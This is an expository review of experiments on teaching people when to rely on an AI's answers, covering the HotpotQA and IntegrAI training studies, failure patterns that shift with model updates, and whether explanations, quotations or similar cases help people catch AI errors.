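The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Answering each question requires facts from two paragraphs. Mozannar and colleagues deleted one useful sentence from each passage so that participants would sometimes have a reason to use the AI, and told them that the AI could see the whole passage.

The researchers first examined one of the best models for this task at the time. They found only a few small groups of questions on which it did unusually badly and no clear difference between topics, so a rule about topics would have been useless. They simulated an AI instead. A program sorted the passages into 11 topics, including plants, films, soccer, universities and politics. For each topic, it randomly set the AI to be always right or always wrong. The wrong answers were plausible, such as an incorrect date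 when the question asked for a date.

This design let the researchers check whether people had learned the right rules, but it also made the failure pattern far simpler than a real model's is likely to be. The pattern was about as easy to learn as possible. Anthis and colleagues, who studied how people react to errors on easy and hard diagrams, suggest that future experiments vary how easily people can learn an AI's error pattern.

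The researchers recruited 150 crowdworkers and randomly assigned 50 to each of three arms:

| | Teaching | LIME-based teaching | No teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with feedback | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Other cases to study | two contrasting questions per case | 9 more, with no need to answer | none |
| Highlighted words | on the contrasting questions | on all 18 cases | none |
| Wrote rules | yes | yes, for the first 9 | no |
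| Saw the AI's answer before deferring in the test | no | no | yes |

The AI got seven of the 15 test questions right. When people in the two taught groups pressed the button, they were approving the AI for a kind of question without seeing its answer, much like certifying it.

### Better on the questions people kept

The experiment scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the words in the given answer that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the person included):

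F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the correct answer is "Blue Paul Terrier" and someone highlights "Paul Terrier", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the scale used here.

| Average F1 | Teaching | No teaching | LIME-based teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| Questions people kept for themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| Questions people deferred | 50.7 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
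| Share of questions deferred | 55.2% | 48.9% | 45.4% |

The taught group did better than both other groups on the questions they answered themselves, but worse than the untaught group on the questions they deferred to the AI. All of these differences were statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer.

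The AI alone scored 46.7, exactly 7 out of 15, so its wrong answers earned nothing. Someone who chose at random when to defer to the AI would therefore average 46.7 on the deferred questions. The taught group averaged 50.7 on theirs, which is barely higher, and the difference is within the 4.7-point margin of error. From the table, they seem to have deferred on about 60% of the questions the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. A person who applied good rules perfectly would have deferred on all of the first group and none of the second. If she also scored 60 on the questions she kept, her overall score would have been about 79.

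### What the three arms can and can't compare

Because the untaught group could reject an AI answer that looked wrong, the similar overall scores could mean that teaching helped about as much as seeing the answers, or that neither helped much. A fourth group with neither teaching nor visible answers would have shown which. The researchers didn't measure how well people did on their own.

Seeing the AI's answers also distorts the separate scores for kept and deferred questions. An untaught person who works out an answer and sees that the AI has the same one may "defer" anyway, because pressing the button is easier than highlighting the answer in the passage. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the untaught group's high score on deferred questions. The same habit would leave fewer easy questions among those the group keeps, lowering its score on them. Both differences between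 the taught and untaught groups could therefore arise even if teaching had no effect on anyone's knowledge of the AI.

The comparison with LIME-based teaching avoids this problem because neither group saw the AI's answers during the test. Both groups had also answered nine questions with feedback, so practice at the task can't explain the gap. The taught group led by 5.3 points overall, which is probably not due to chance, judging by the margins of error. Mozannar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the training in this experiment had improved performance by 5%. That figure matches the lead over LIME-based teaching, but the lead over no teaching was only 0.6 points.

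However, everyone in the LIME arm also studied labelled cases, and more of them than the nine in the main arm. The main arm included explanations too, as highlighted and typical words. The arms differed in the choice of cases, the contrasting questions and the description of each region. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about how to teach with labelled cases, but none about whether labelled cases work better than explanations.

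### Half the class wrote the right rules

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew the correct rules, each of which was that the AI is good or bad at a particular topic. They read everyone's rules without looking at the test scores and judged that 25 of the 50 people in the teaching arm had drawn the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 with LIME-based teaching, a statistically significant difference.

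The rule "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants" counted as right. Fourteen people in the teaching arm wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question. One thought the AI did better when the question and the passage used the same phrases. Another wrote that it did poorly on "multi-faceted questions about continental species", which fits the plant question but few others. The other 11 wrote irrelevant rules, such as "AI omitted important terms".

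People with the right rules did better on the test:

| Average F1, teaching arm | Right rules (25 people) | Other rules (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Questions people kept for themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Questions people deferred | 53.4 | 50.0 |

The nine-point overall difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the right rules caused the higher scores, because participants weren't randomly assigned to write them. Attentive people who read well are more likely both to spot the topic of nine passages and to find the answers in 15 new ones.

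The details in the table favour that explanation. If the rules had made the difference, people who wrote good ones should have been much better at choosing which questions to defer. But they led by only 3.4 points on deferred questions, well within the margin of error, compared with 13.3 points on the questions they answered themselves, where the score depends largely on their own reading. They were also faster, at 0.54 minutes per question against 0.68.

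For the same reason, it would be a mistake to compare the 62.8 with the untaught group's 57.6, which would compare the better half of one group with the whole of another. A fair test would give correct rules to a random half of the participants, which is possible when a program writes the rules.

The comparison of 25 people with 14 doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned people to the arms at random. The contrasting questions and typical words, together with the different choice of cases, probably helped people find the right rules. But this can't fully explain the taught group's higher scores. Even if finding a right rule raised a person's score by nine points, 11 more people with right rules out of 50 would raise the group's average by only about two points, not five.

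### Why people with the right rules still deferred badly

People with the right rules seem to have deferred to the AI on about 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong. They can't have forgotten their rules, which were on the screen. Each correct answer earned a bonus, so they also had a reason to try.

It may have been hard to tell which rule applied. One test passage was about two films, one of them based on a book about golf, and the question was which film came out first. The rules shown beside it listed books and writers among the AI's strengths and films among its weaknesses. The question is about films, but a person could easily think it was about books or sport. Many HotpotQA questions connect two subjects like this, and the program had sorted the questions by how similar their passages were overall, which a reader can't see.

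In a later study with similar results, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), people learned written descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses. They became better at predicting its failures in most subjects but worse in a few, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

Stringham and colleagues also point out that someone may know the AI is weak on a question and defer anyway, because she can't answer it herself. The deleted sentences made this likely in the HotpotQA experiment. When the AI is always wrong, even a wild guess is better than deferring, but the rule "bad at plants" doesn't make that clear. She may reasonably think the AI still has a better chance of being right than she does. Her score would then not show that she had learned where the AI is weak.

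People may also apply a lesson beyond its topic, although the model of the learner assumes they keep separate rules for separate regions. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths, and estimated how well an AI or another person had done on them. They expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of question than a human's. Someone with that expectation may find it hard to believe that an AI can answer perfectly on politics but very badly on plants.

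The HotpotQA test included two topics that the nine solved questions hadn't covered, but it had too few questions on them to show whether people could apply what they had learned to new topics. On deferred questions, the taught group scored 51.4 for familiar topics and 43.0 (±17 points) for the two new ones.

A much larger dataset partly supports the 2022 model of the learner. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw how a language model had answered one question and then reconsidered how likely it was to get another right. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so they do tend to apply what they learn only to similar questions. But they seem to generalise more from wrong answers than from right ones. A program trained on these judgements estimated that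 people would change their minds in 46% of pairs after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The 2022 model doesn't account for this difference.

Vafa and colleagues also tested what determines whether people carry a lesson over from one question to another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a predictor that used whether the first answer was correct and whether the two questions shared a subject scored 0.69. Another, based on general-purpose embeddings like those Mozannar and colleagues used to measure similarity, scored 0.68. A language model trained on people's judgements scored 0.81. Neither a shared subject nor a standard measure of text similarity fully captures which questions people consider alike, so a program that relies on them will sometimes draw regions that the learner would not.

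## Adding written descriptions of failure: traffic lights and exam questions

Half of the people in the HotpotQA experiment failed to write correct rules about the AI, even after seeing nine carefully chosen cases. In a 2023 follow-up, Mozannar and colleagues had a program, IntegrAI, write the rules, and tested it with real AI models instead of a simulated one. On blurred photographs of roads, people with the full training were 82.6% accurate, compared with 77.2% for people without it. On exam questions, the training made no difference.

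### From people's habits to a sentence

IntegrAI starts with data on what people already do. For the road photographs, 25 people looked for traffic lights, first alone and then with the AI's answer on the screen. They could press a "Use AI Answer" button, which recorded when they relied on the AI. This produced data on 400 photographs, and a statistical model estimated how people would behave on the rest.

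The program then looks for a region, meaning a group of similar photographs for which one piece of advice ("rely on the AI" or "ignore the AI") would prevent many errors:

gain = errors with people's current habits − errors if everyone followed the advice.

Suppose people with the AI's help would be wrong on 25 of 100 photographs of highways at night, and the AI alone would be wrong on 12. Advising people to rely on the AI for these photographs then has a gain of 13. If people already followed the AI on them, the gain would be zero and the program would search for another group of photographs. By this measure, even a serious weakness in the AI isn't worth teaching people about if they already work around it.

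Like the 2022 method, the program compares inputs by their embeddings and adds regions one at a time. It adjusts each region's centre, radius and shape to maximize the gain. A region must not be too small or too large, and the same advice should apply to most of its photographs.

A language model then writes a description of each region. It receives captions of 15 photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The program tests this sentence by finding an outside photograph that fits it well and an inside one that fits it badly. It then adds their captions to the model's examples and asks the model for a better sentence.

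In one example, the region consisted of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not that the road was empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The program found a busy city street at night that fitted this description, and two rounds later the description included the word "uncongested".

### A lesson about highways at night

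The program found ten regions for the traffic-light study. It described one as "mostly highways at night and during clear weather", followed by a list of vehicles and signs. The advice for that region was to rely on the AI.

In a lesson on this region, the learner sees a blurred photograph with the AI's answer, its confidence and a box around any traffic light it has detected. She gives her own answer or presses the button to use the AI's. The screen then shows whether she was right and whether the AI was. She then learns that the photograph belongs to a larger group, and sees the group's description, the advice, how accurate people and the AI are on the group, and a gallery of more of its photographs. At the end of the course, she repeats the lessons whose photographs she got wrong.

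Everyone in the study, trained or not, also saw an information card about the AI. It gave the AI's overall accuracy (78%) and its accuracy on certain kinds of photograph, such as 86% when there was no traffic light and 62% when there were one to four. Participants didn't know how many lights a blurred photograph contained, but they could infer from the card that the AI often missed lights, so its "no" answers were worth checking.

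### Traffic lights in blurred photographs

Mozannar and colleagues tested 50 people in each condition on 20 photographs:

| Condition | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 16.5% |
| Cases and feedback only | 80.4% | 24.4% |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% |
| Full lessons, plus advice during the test | 79.9% | 66.5% |
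| Advice during the test only | 81.4% | 21.4% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no lessons, a statistically significant gain (*p* = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who took these lessons also scored higher than either the AI or people working alone, which is rare in this field. Repeating the advice during the test didn't help them further. They pressed the button on two-thirds of the photographs, and their accuracy was close to the AI's.

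The group with only cases and feedback scored 80.4%, which was not significantly higher than 77.2% (corrected *p* = .261). Mozannar and colleagues infer that practice alone doesn't explain the gain from the full lessons, and that the regions IntegrAI found may have contributed. But one result can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably from each other. The standard errors of the two trained groups were 1.3 and 1.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between them is

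√(1.3² + 1.4²) ≈ 1.9 points.

The lead of 2.2 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 5.9, and chance could easily have produced it. The study would have needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The two groups also studied different regions. The group given only cases and feedback saw cases from regions found by DOMINO, a method that looks for groups of inputs on which a model errs, without considering what people do. In simulations of a person who always follows the advice, the person erred on 17.8% of traffic-light photographs with IntegrAI's regions and 18.9% with DOMINO's. The choice of regions could therefore account for about half of the 2.2-point difference. Both groups would have to study the same regions to isolate the effect of the descriptions.

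One of the ten descriptions reads "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Several others are nearly as vague, so they could hardly have helped a learner decide which photographs to leave to the AI. In the test with planted regions, both IntegrAI and the greedy method recovered those in the road photographs barely better than chance.

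The gain may have come from other parts of the lessons. Feedback on blurred photographs can teach people what a blurred traffic light looks like, which helps them with or without the AI. People may also have learned that the AI was better than they had thought. Both trained groups pressed the button on about a quarter of the photographs, compared with a sixth in the untrained group. The cases and feedback may therefore have been enough to change how much people relied on the AI.

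Every group that used the AI saw its box and confidence score, so the study measured what lessons add to this kind of explanation. It didn't compare lessons with explanations.

### Exam questions with GPT-3.5

The other task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. People saw an answer from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers picked 14 subjects: five in which GPT-3.5 did unusually well, five in which it did unusually badly, and four in between. The course had seven lessons, and the test had 15 questions.

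People who had GPT-3.5's help scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without them. GPT-3.5 alone scored 72.9%, and people without its help scored only 52.8%. Another group had no lessons but received IntegrAI's advice during the test, and scored 69.8%. The drop from 75.0% could be due to chance (corrected *p* = .10), but some of the advice was bad. In a sample screen, people had to pick a physical trait that a child could inherit. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered "tooth gap", but the advice was to ignore it, on the grounds that the AI is often wrong on "various questions on different topics".

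Mozannar and colleagues suggest several reasons why the lessons didn't help. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points better than the participants, so overriding it would have helped on few questions. Its explanations sometimes revealed that it had no good answer, for example when they included a claim that the question didn't contain enough information. The untrained group had also seen an information card.

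The card seems particularly important because it gave even the "untrained" group a short, precise list of failure patterns. It showed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, including 86% in psychology and sociology, 44% in moral scenarios, 43% in machine learning and 42% in global facts. The study can therefore show only that the lessons added nothing noticeable to that list.

Even if people had learned perfectly, the experiment might not have detected the benefit. Suppose someone who would normally accept all of GPT-3.5's answers learns to override it in its three worst subjects, which make up 3/14 of the test. If she gets 52.8% of those questions right by herself, she gains about 10 points on them, which raises her total score by about 2 points. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups was almost 5 points.

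### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues investigated the null result in December 2025. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's mistakes had no pattern worth teaching. To check this, they defined two measures for any group of questions:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = the model's errors in the group ÷ its correct answers in the group.

Suppose a model answers 200 maths questions and gets 50 wrong:

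| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 10 | 10 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Word problems | 30 | 90 | 60% | 0.33 |
| Roman numerals | 3 | 1 | 6% | 3.0 |
| Everything else | 7 | 49 | 14% | 0.14 |

Fractions are worth a lesson because they account for a fifth of the errors and the model gets half of all fraction questions wrong. A warning about Roman numerals would be accurate but would rarely matter. A warning about word problems would be too broad, because a user who avoided the model on all of them would avoid 30 wrong answers but lose 90 right ones.

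Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cut-off, which means the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They found groups that met it in both datasets, so a lack of failure patterns can't explain the null result. In MMLU's health subjects, two groups accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. In its maths subjects, every group met the cut-off, so the lesson would be to avoid GPT-3.5 for maths.

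However, neither measure accounts for whether the person would do any better than the model. A model that is right on 60% of a group has an error ratio of 0.67, well above the cut-off, but the average participant in the 2023 study scored only 52.8% alone, so a warning against the model could make that person's answers worse. IntegrAI's gain avoids this problem because it compares the AI with what people would otherwise do.

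Another possibility was that programs describe the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on known patterns, which were school standards or exam subjects with a high error ratio. A language model rated how well each method's closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.25, depending on the model and dataset. A score of 3 often means that the description omits something important. IntegrAI's description for abstract algebra, for example, was about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning".

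A much simpler method is to give GPT-4o all of the wrongly answered questions and ask what they have in common. This often did better, with scores of up to 4.5, and its description for abstract algebra mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups. But it scored as low as 2.2 on the health subjects. The ratings also don't penalize descriptions that match no real weakness.

The test put IntegrAI at some disadvantage, because it used no data on people's habits and assumed that they would always rely on the model. Still, vague descriptions are a plausible reason for the null result, and the descriptions in the traffic-light study were also vague.

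### Judging when to use the model

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure. In their own study, 20 people decided for each of 20 multiple-choice questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned IntegrAI's descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again in a different order. The descriptions and most of the questions came from the 2023 study.

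Of the 20 participants, 18 improved. The average gain was statistically significant (*p* = .0009) and large by the usual standards (Cohen's *d* = 0.88). But the study had no control group, so some people may have improved just because they had more time to think about the same questions. The test gave no feedback, so repeating it wouldn't have revealed the answers, but a group that did both rounds without lessons would have shown how much repetition alone helped.

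The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted the answers of only two out of six. People who know the researchers are likely to try harder, and could ask for help if the task confused them. So the result is better evidence that willing people can learn such lessons than that ordinary users will learn them.

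The scoring causes a bigger problem. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the correct choice for these was "uncertain". Before the lessons, nobody got them right, since nobody could know which topics the lessons would leave out. Afterwards, people got 63% of them right. If these were five of the 20 questions, they raised the average score by 0.63 × 5/20, or about 16 points. The average gain was 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 for the others. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning when to pick "uncertain" rather than from predicting GPT-3.5's errors better.

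Some of the remaining gains were impressive, but there were losses too:

| Questions | Correct before the lessons | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved in nine of the 14 subjects, and the descriptions mentioned all of these except business ethics. They got worse in four subjects that the descriptions didn't mention. One of these was moral scenarios, where GPT-3.5 got most questions wrong, but people expected it to fail on only three after the lessons, down from 16 before. The likely cause is a lesson that the model does well on sociology, with a description that began "questions related to sociology". A question about whether someone behaved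 badly can look like a sociology question.

People made the reverse mistake with statistics and machine learning. They seem to have applied the warning about "math and involving quantitative calculations" to these subjects and expected failure more often. For machine learning, that was a reasonable prediction, since GPT-3.5's accuracy in the subject was 43%.

One possible remedy is to show people questions that seem to fit a description but don't. IntegrAI finds such questions when it writes the descriptions, but its gallery contains only examples from inside the region. The 2022 training showed contrasting questions from outside the region, but these sometimes misled people too.

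Stringham and colleagues conclude that teaching failure patterns can work and that measuring team accuracy had obscured this. That is possible, but nobody has measured both outcomes in the same people, and only the 2023 study had an untrained comparison group. The two measures also capture different things, as the example of Dr Pell showed. His knowledge of the AI's errors would be more useful if he could pass the surgical films to a colleague, but participants in these experiments had nobody else to ask.

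### When the model changes

Failure patterns are specific to each model. On 4,900 school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups above their cut-off for GPT-3.5 and only one for its successor, GPT-4o. After the switch, at least four of the five warnings a person had learned for GPT-3.5 would be outdated. Outdated warnings waste time, but an update can also introduce errors that nobody has warned about.

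*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines negative flips, which are questions that an old version of a model got right and its replacement gets wrong. For example, one update changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, depending on the model, and each update failed between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu tried to predict the losses from the models' confidence and from how far the update had shifted their outputs, but no single signal worked best for every task and every update. They tested fairly small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters.

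Updated commercial models can also misjudge cases that earlier versions judged correctly. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human graders on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A lesson about a model's weaknesses may therefore apply to one way of using it but not another.

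Sometimes an update creates a failure pattern that is easy to describe. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to a model that ranks emergency patients by their risk of needing admission. Adding laboratory results improved the model's predictions overall, but patients without laboratory results moved down the list. Of those patients who were later admitted, 4.2% were in the top fifth of the list, compared with 18.8% after retraining without the new data. The drop was nearly the same in data from a second hospital.

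A nurse who had learned to rely on the old list would have no reason to suspect this. A hospital could teach her that the new model underrates patients who haven't had tests, but it could also fix the list. Siddappa and colleagues set separate alert thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results, which restored most or all of the lost alerts with almost no drawback.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that after such changes, a user's understanding can still be based on an earlier version of the system, but that announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but not for smaller changes, even if they affect when people should rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, so that users hear about a change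 once it is large enough to matter for their work.

None of these studies followed people who had learned a model's weaknesses, so it is unclear how long they would keep acting on an outdated lesson. But anyone who has kept the labelled cases can check the lessons fairly easily. A hospital can run the old films through the new version, recompute the error ratio for each failure pattern, and drop the warnings that no longer apply. It would also need a fresh random sample of films, because films chosen to show the old version's weaknesses may not reveal new ones.

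## Explanations and similar cases shown at the moment of decision

People forget lessons about a model's weaknesses, misapply them, or keep using them after the model has changed. An interface can instead help with each case as it comes up, by giving reasons for the AI's answer or showing similar past cases. The best reasons let a person check the answer herself, so she doesn't need to know anything about the model's track record.

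### Checking a route through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. Suppose an AI answers that there is a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that may take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

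Even a poor AI is useful if people can check its answers. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person is right 80% of the time alone, and the AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell whether the AI is right, she accepts the correct 10% of its answers and solves the other cases herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

But most explanations don't make checking easier. Highlighted words can show why a model classified a film review as positive, but a person still has to read the review to find out whether the writer liked the film. The reasons behind a wrong answer are often plausible, and seeing bad reasons behind a right answer can lead people to reject good advice. Even in the maze, a drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Fok and Weld also expect that showing a route to one exit won't help much when the question is which of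 three exits is closest, because people would need to see the shortest route to each.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and people with the AI always did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow checking, and people with the AI beat both in only three. In those three, they also beat both when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

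In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) showed people mazes and asked which of four exits they could reach. The AI was right 80% of the time, and it explained its answer with either a drawn route or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". The researchers theorised that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. A drawn route should therefore reduce overreliance most in big mazes, which are hard to solve alone, and a list of directions should help less. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, report that the paper's five studies supported the theory: explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when good performance paid more.

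The mazes were a favourable test because the AI's route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Real explanations rarely have such an obvious flaw. Participants had also practised with the AI and received immediate feedback, so they had a chance to see it make mistakes before the test began.

### Quotations for fact-checkers

Fact-checking is a more realistic example. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers then took the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, on which it was right only 60.5% of the time, and showed different parts of its output to different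 groups of about 72 people.

The best version showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, people who saw this version were 79.3% accurate, against 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the assistant was right (86%), but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

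A quotation from a reliable source is direct evidence of whether a sentence is true, so people can judge the sentence for themselves. Selecting the quotations seems to have mattered, since search results alone didn't help. But as Jain and colleagues point out, the assistant may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show that bad evidence is harmless.

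The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. The quotations belong to the first group, while most explanations belong to the second and have a weaker record.

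### Reasons for a used-car price

The 2026 experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations from the language model GPT-5.1, which judged from photographs and specifications whether a used car's asking price was reasonable. Each of the 240 participants judged 16 cars with the model's advice, and half also saw its explanations. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers, which participants never saw.

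Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode stayed about the same, at 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effects on correct and wrong advice did not differ significantly in a direct test, so explanations may have made people more willing to agree with the AI rather than better at recognising good advice.

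That still made them more accurate, because the AI was right 75% of the time:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

With an AI that was right only half the time, the same changes would have added just 1.2 points.

GPT-5.1's reasons were about photographs and specifications that participants could already see, whereas the fact-checkers' quotations gave participants new information to judge. The result also matches an earlier meta-analysis, cited in the paper, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations to the AI's answer didn't improve it further.

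Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign that the advice was right, but people found it convincing. Showing the verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0% when the verdicts agreed, and made no difference when they disagreed. Similar cases could reassure people in the same way if they seem to confirm the AI's answer.

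### Two similar cases with both answers

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people similar cases with both the true answer and the AI's answer, so the cases were fully labelled. The 26 participants were highly educated, and most had experience with machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The AI models were simple by today's standards.

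Participants practised on five cases with feedback and then judged 16 cases alone. Later they judged the same 16 again with the AI's answer, thinking aloud as they did so. For eight of the cases, they saw how much each word or fact had influenced the AI, according to LIME. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases. Combining the two tasks gives these results:

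| Help | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% | 61% |
| AI's answer and feature weights | 88% | 21% | 63% |
| AI's answer and two similar cases | 88% | 44% | 71% |

The two kinds of explanation worked equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights did about half as well as they had alone, while people shown similar cases did as well as they had alone.

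The detailed results suggest why. They show how the AI had done on the two similar cases each time:

| AI's answers to the two similar cases | Decisions | AI wrong on the new case | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 59 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

When the AI got both similar cases wrong, it was always wrong on the new one too, and people nearly always overrode it. In the remaining cases, people were right on only 14 of the AI's 55 errors (25%), not much better than with feature weights. So nearly all the benefit came from cases shown with two AI errors, which people could recognise only because they saw both answers. When the AI got both similar cases right, people usually trusted it, even though it was wrong on about a quarter of the new cases.

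The study was small, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The AI was wrong on 37.5% of the test cases, compared with 19% to 25% in ordinary use, so people would normally see pairs of errors less often. Nobody saw the AI's answer alone, so it is unclear whether similar cases reduced overreliance or feature weights increased it. People were also poor judges of what helped them, since seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights did better with similar cases.

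### Two similar birds without labels

Casolin and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs. Each person had a reference picture of every species and gave an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12. The AI's explanation consisted of highlighted pixels, the two most similar photographs from its training data, or both. The similar photographs had no labels, because the researchers wanted each kind of explanation to contain about the same information.

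| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups shown similar photographs were significantly more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice than the group without explanations. They were also significantly more likely to accept correct advice than people who saw only highlighted pixels. None of the explanations led to better final decisions than the AI's suggestion alone.

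In a second task, people predicted the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had named, people predicted its answer about 34 percentage points more often than with highlighted pixels. The photographs helped people work out the AI's answer but not decide whether to accept it.

The results of the two studies differ when the AI is wrong. In the first, people with similar cases did as well as they had alone, and in the second, similar photographs led more people to abandon right answers. The labels are the most likely reason, because the benefit that Chen and colleagues found came from pairs of errors, and nobody could have spotted an error among the unlabelled photographs. In an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues discuss, Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly and found no advantage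 over feature weights, which is consistent with this explanation.

But neither study varied only the labels. The participants in the first study had practised with feedback, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful. They also judged profiles and biographies, which are harder to compare at a glance than birds are.

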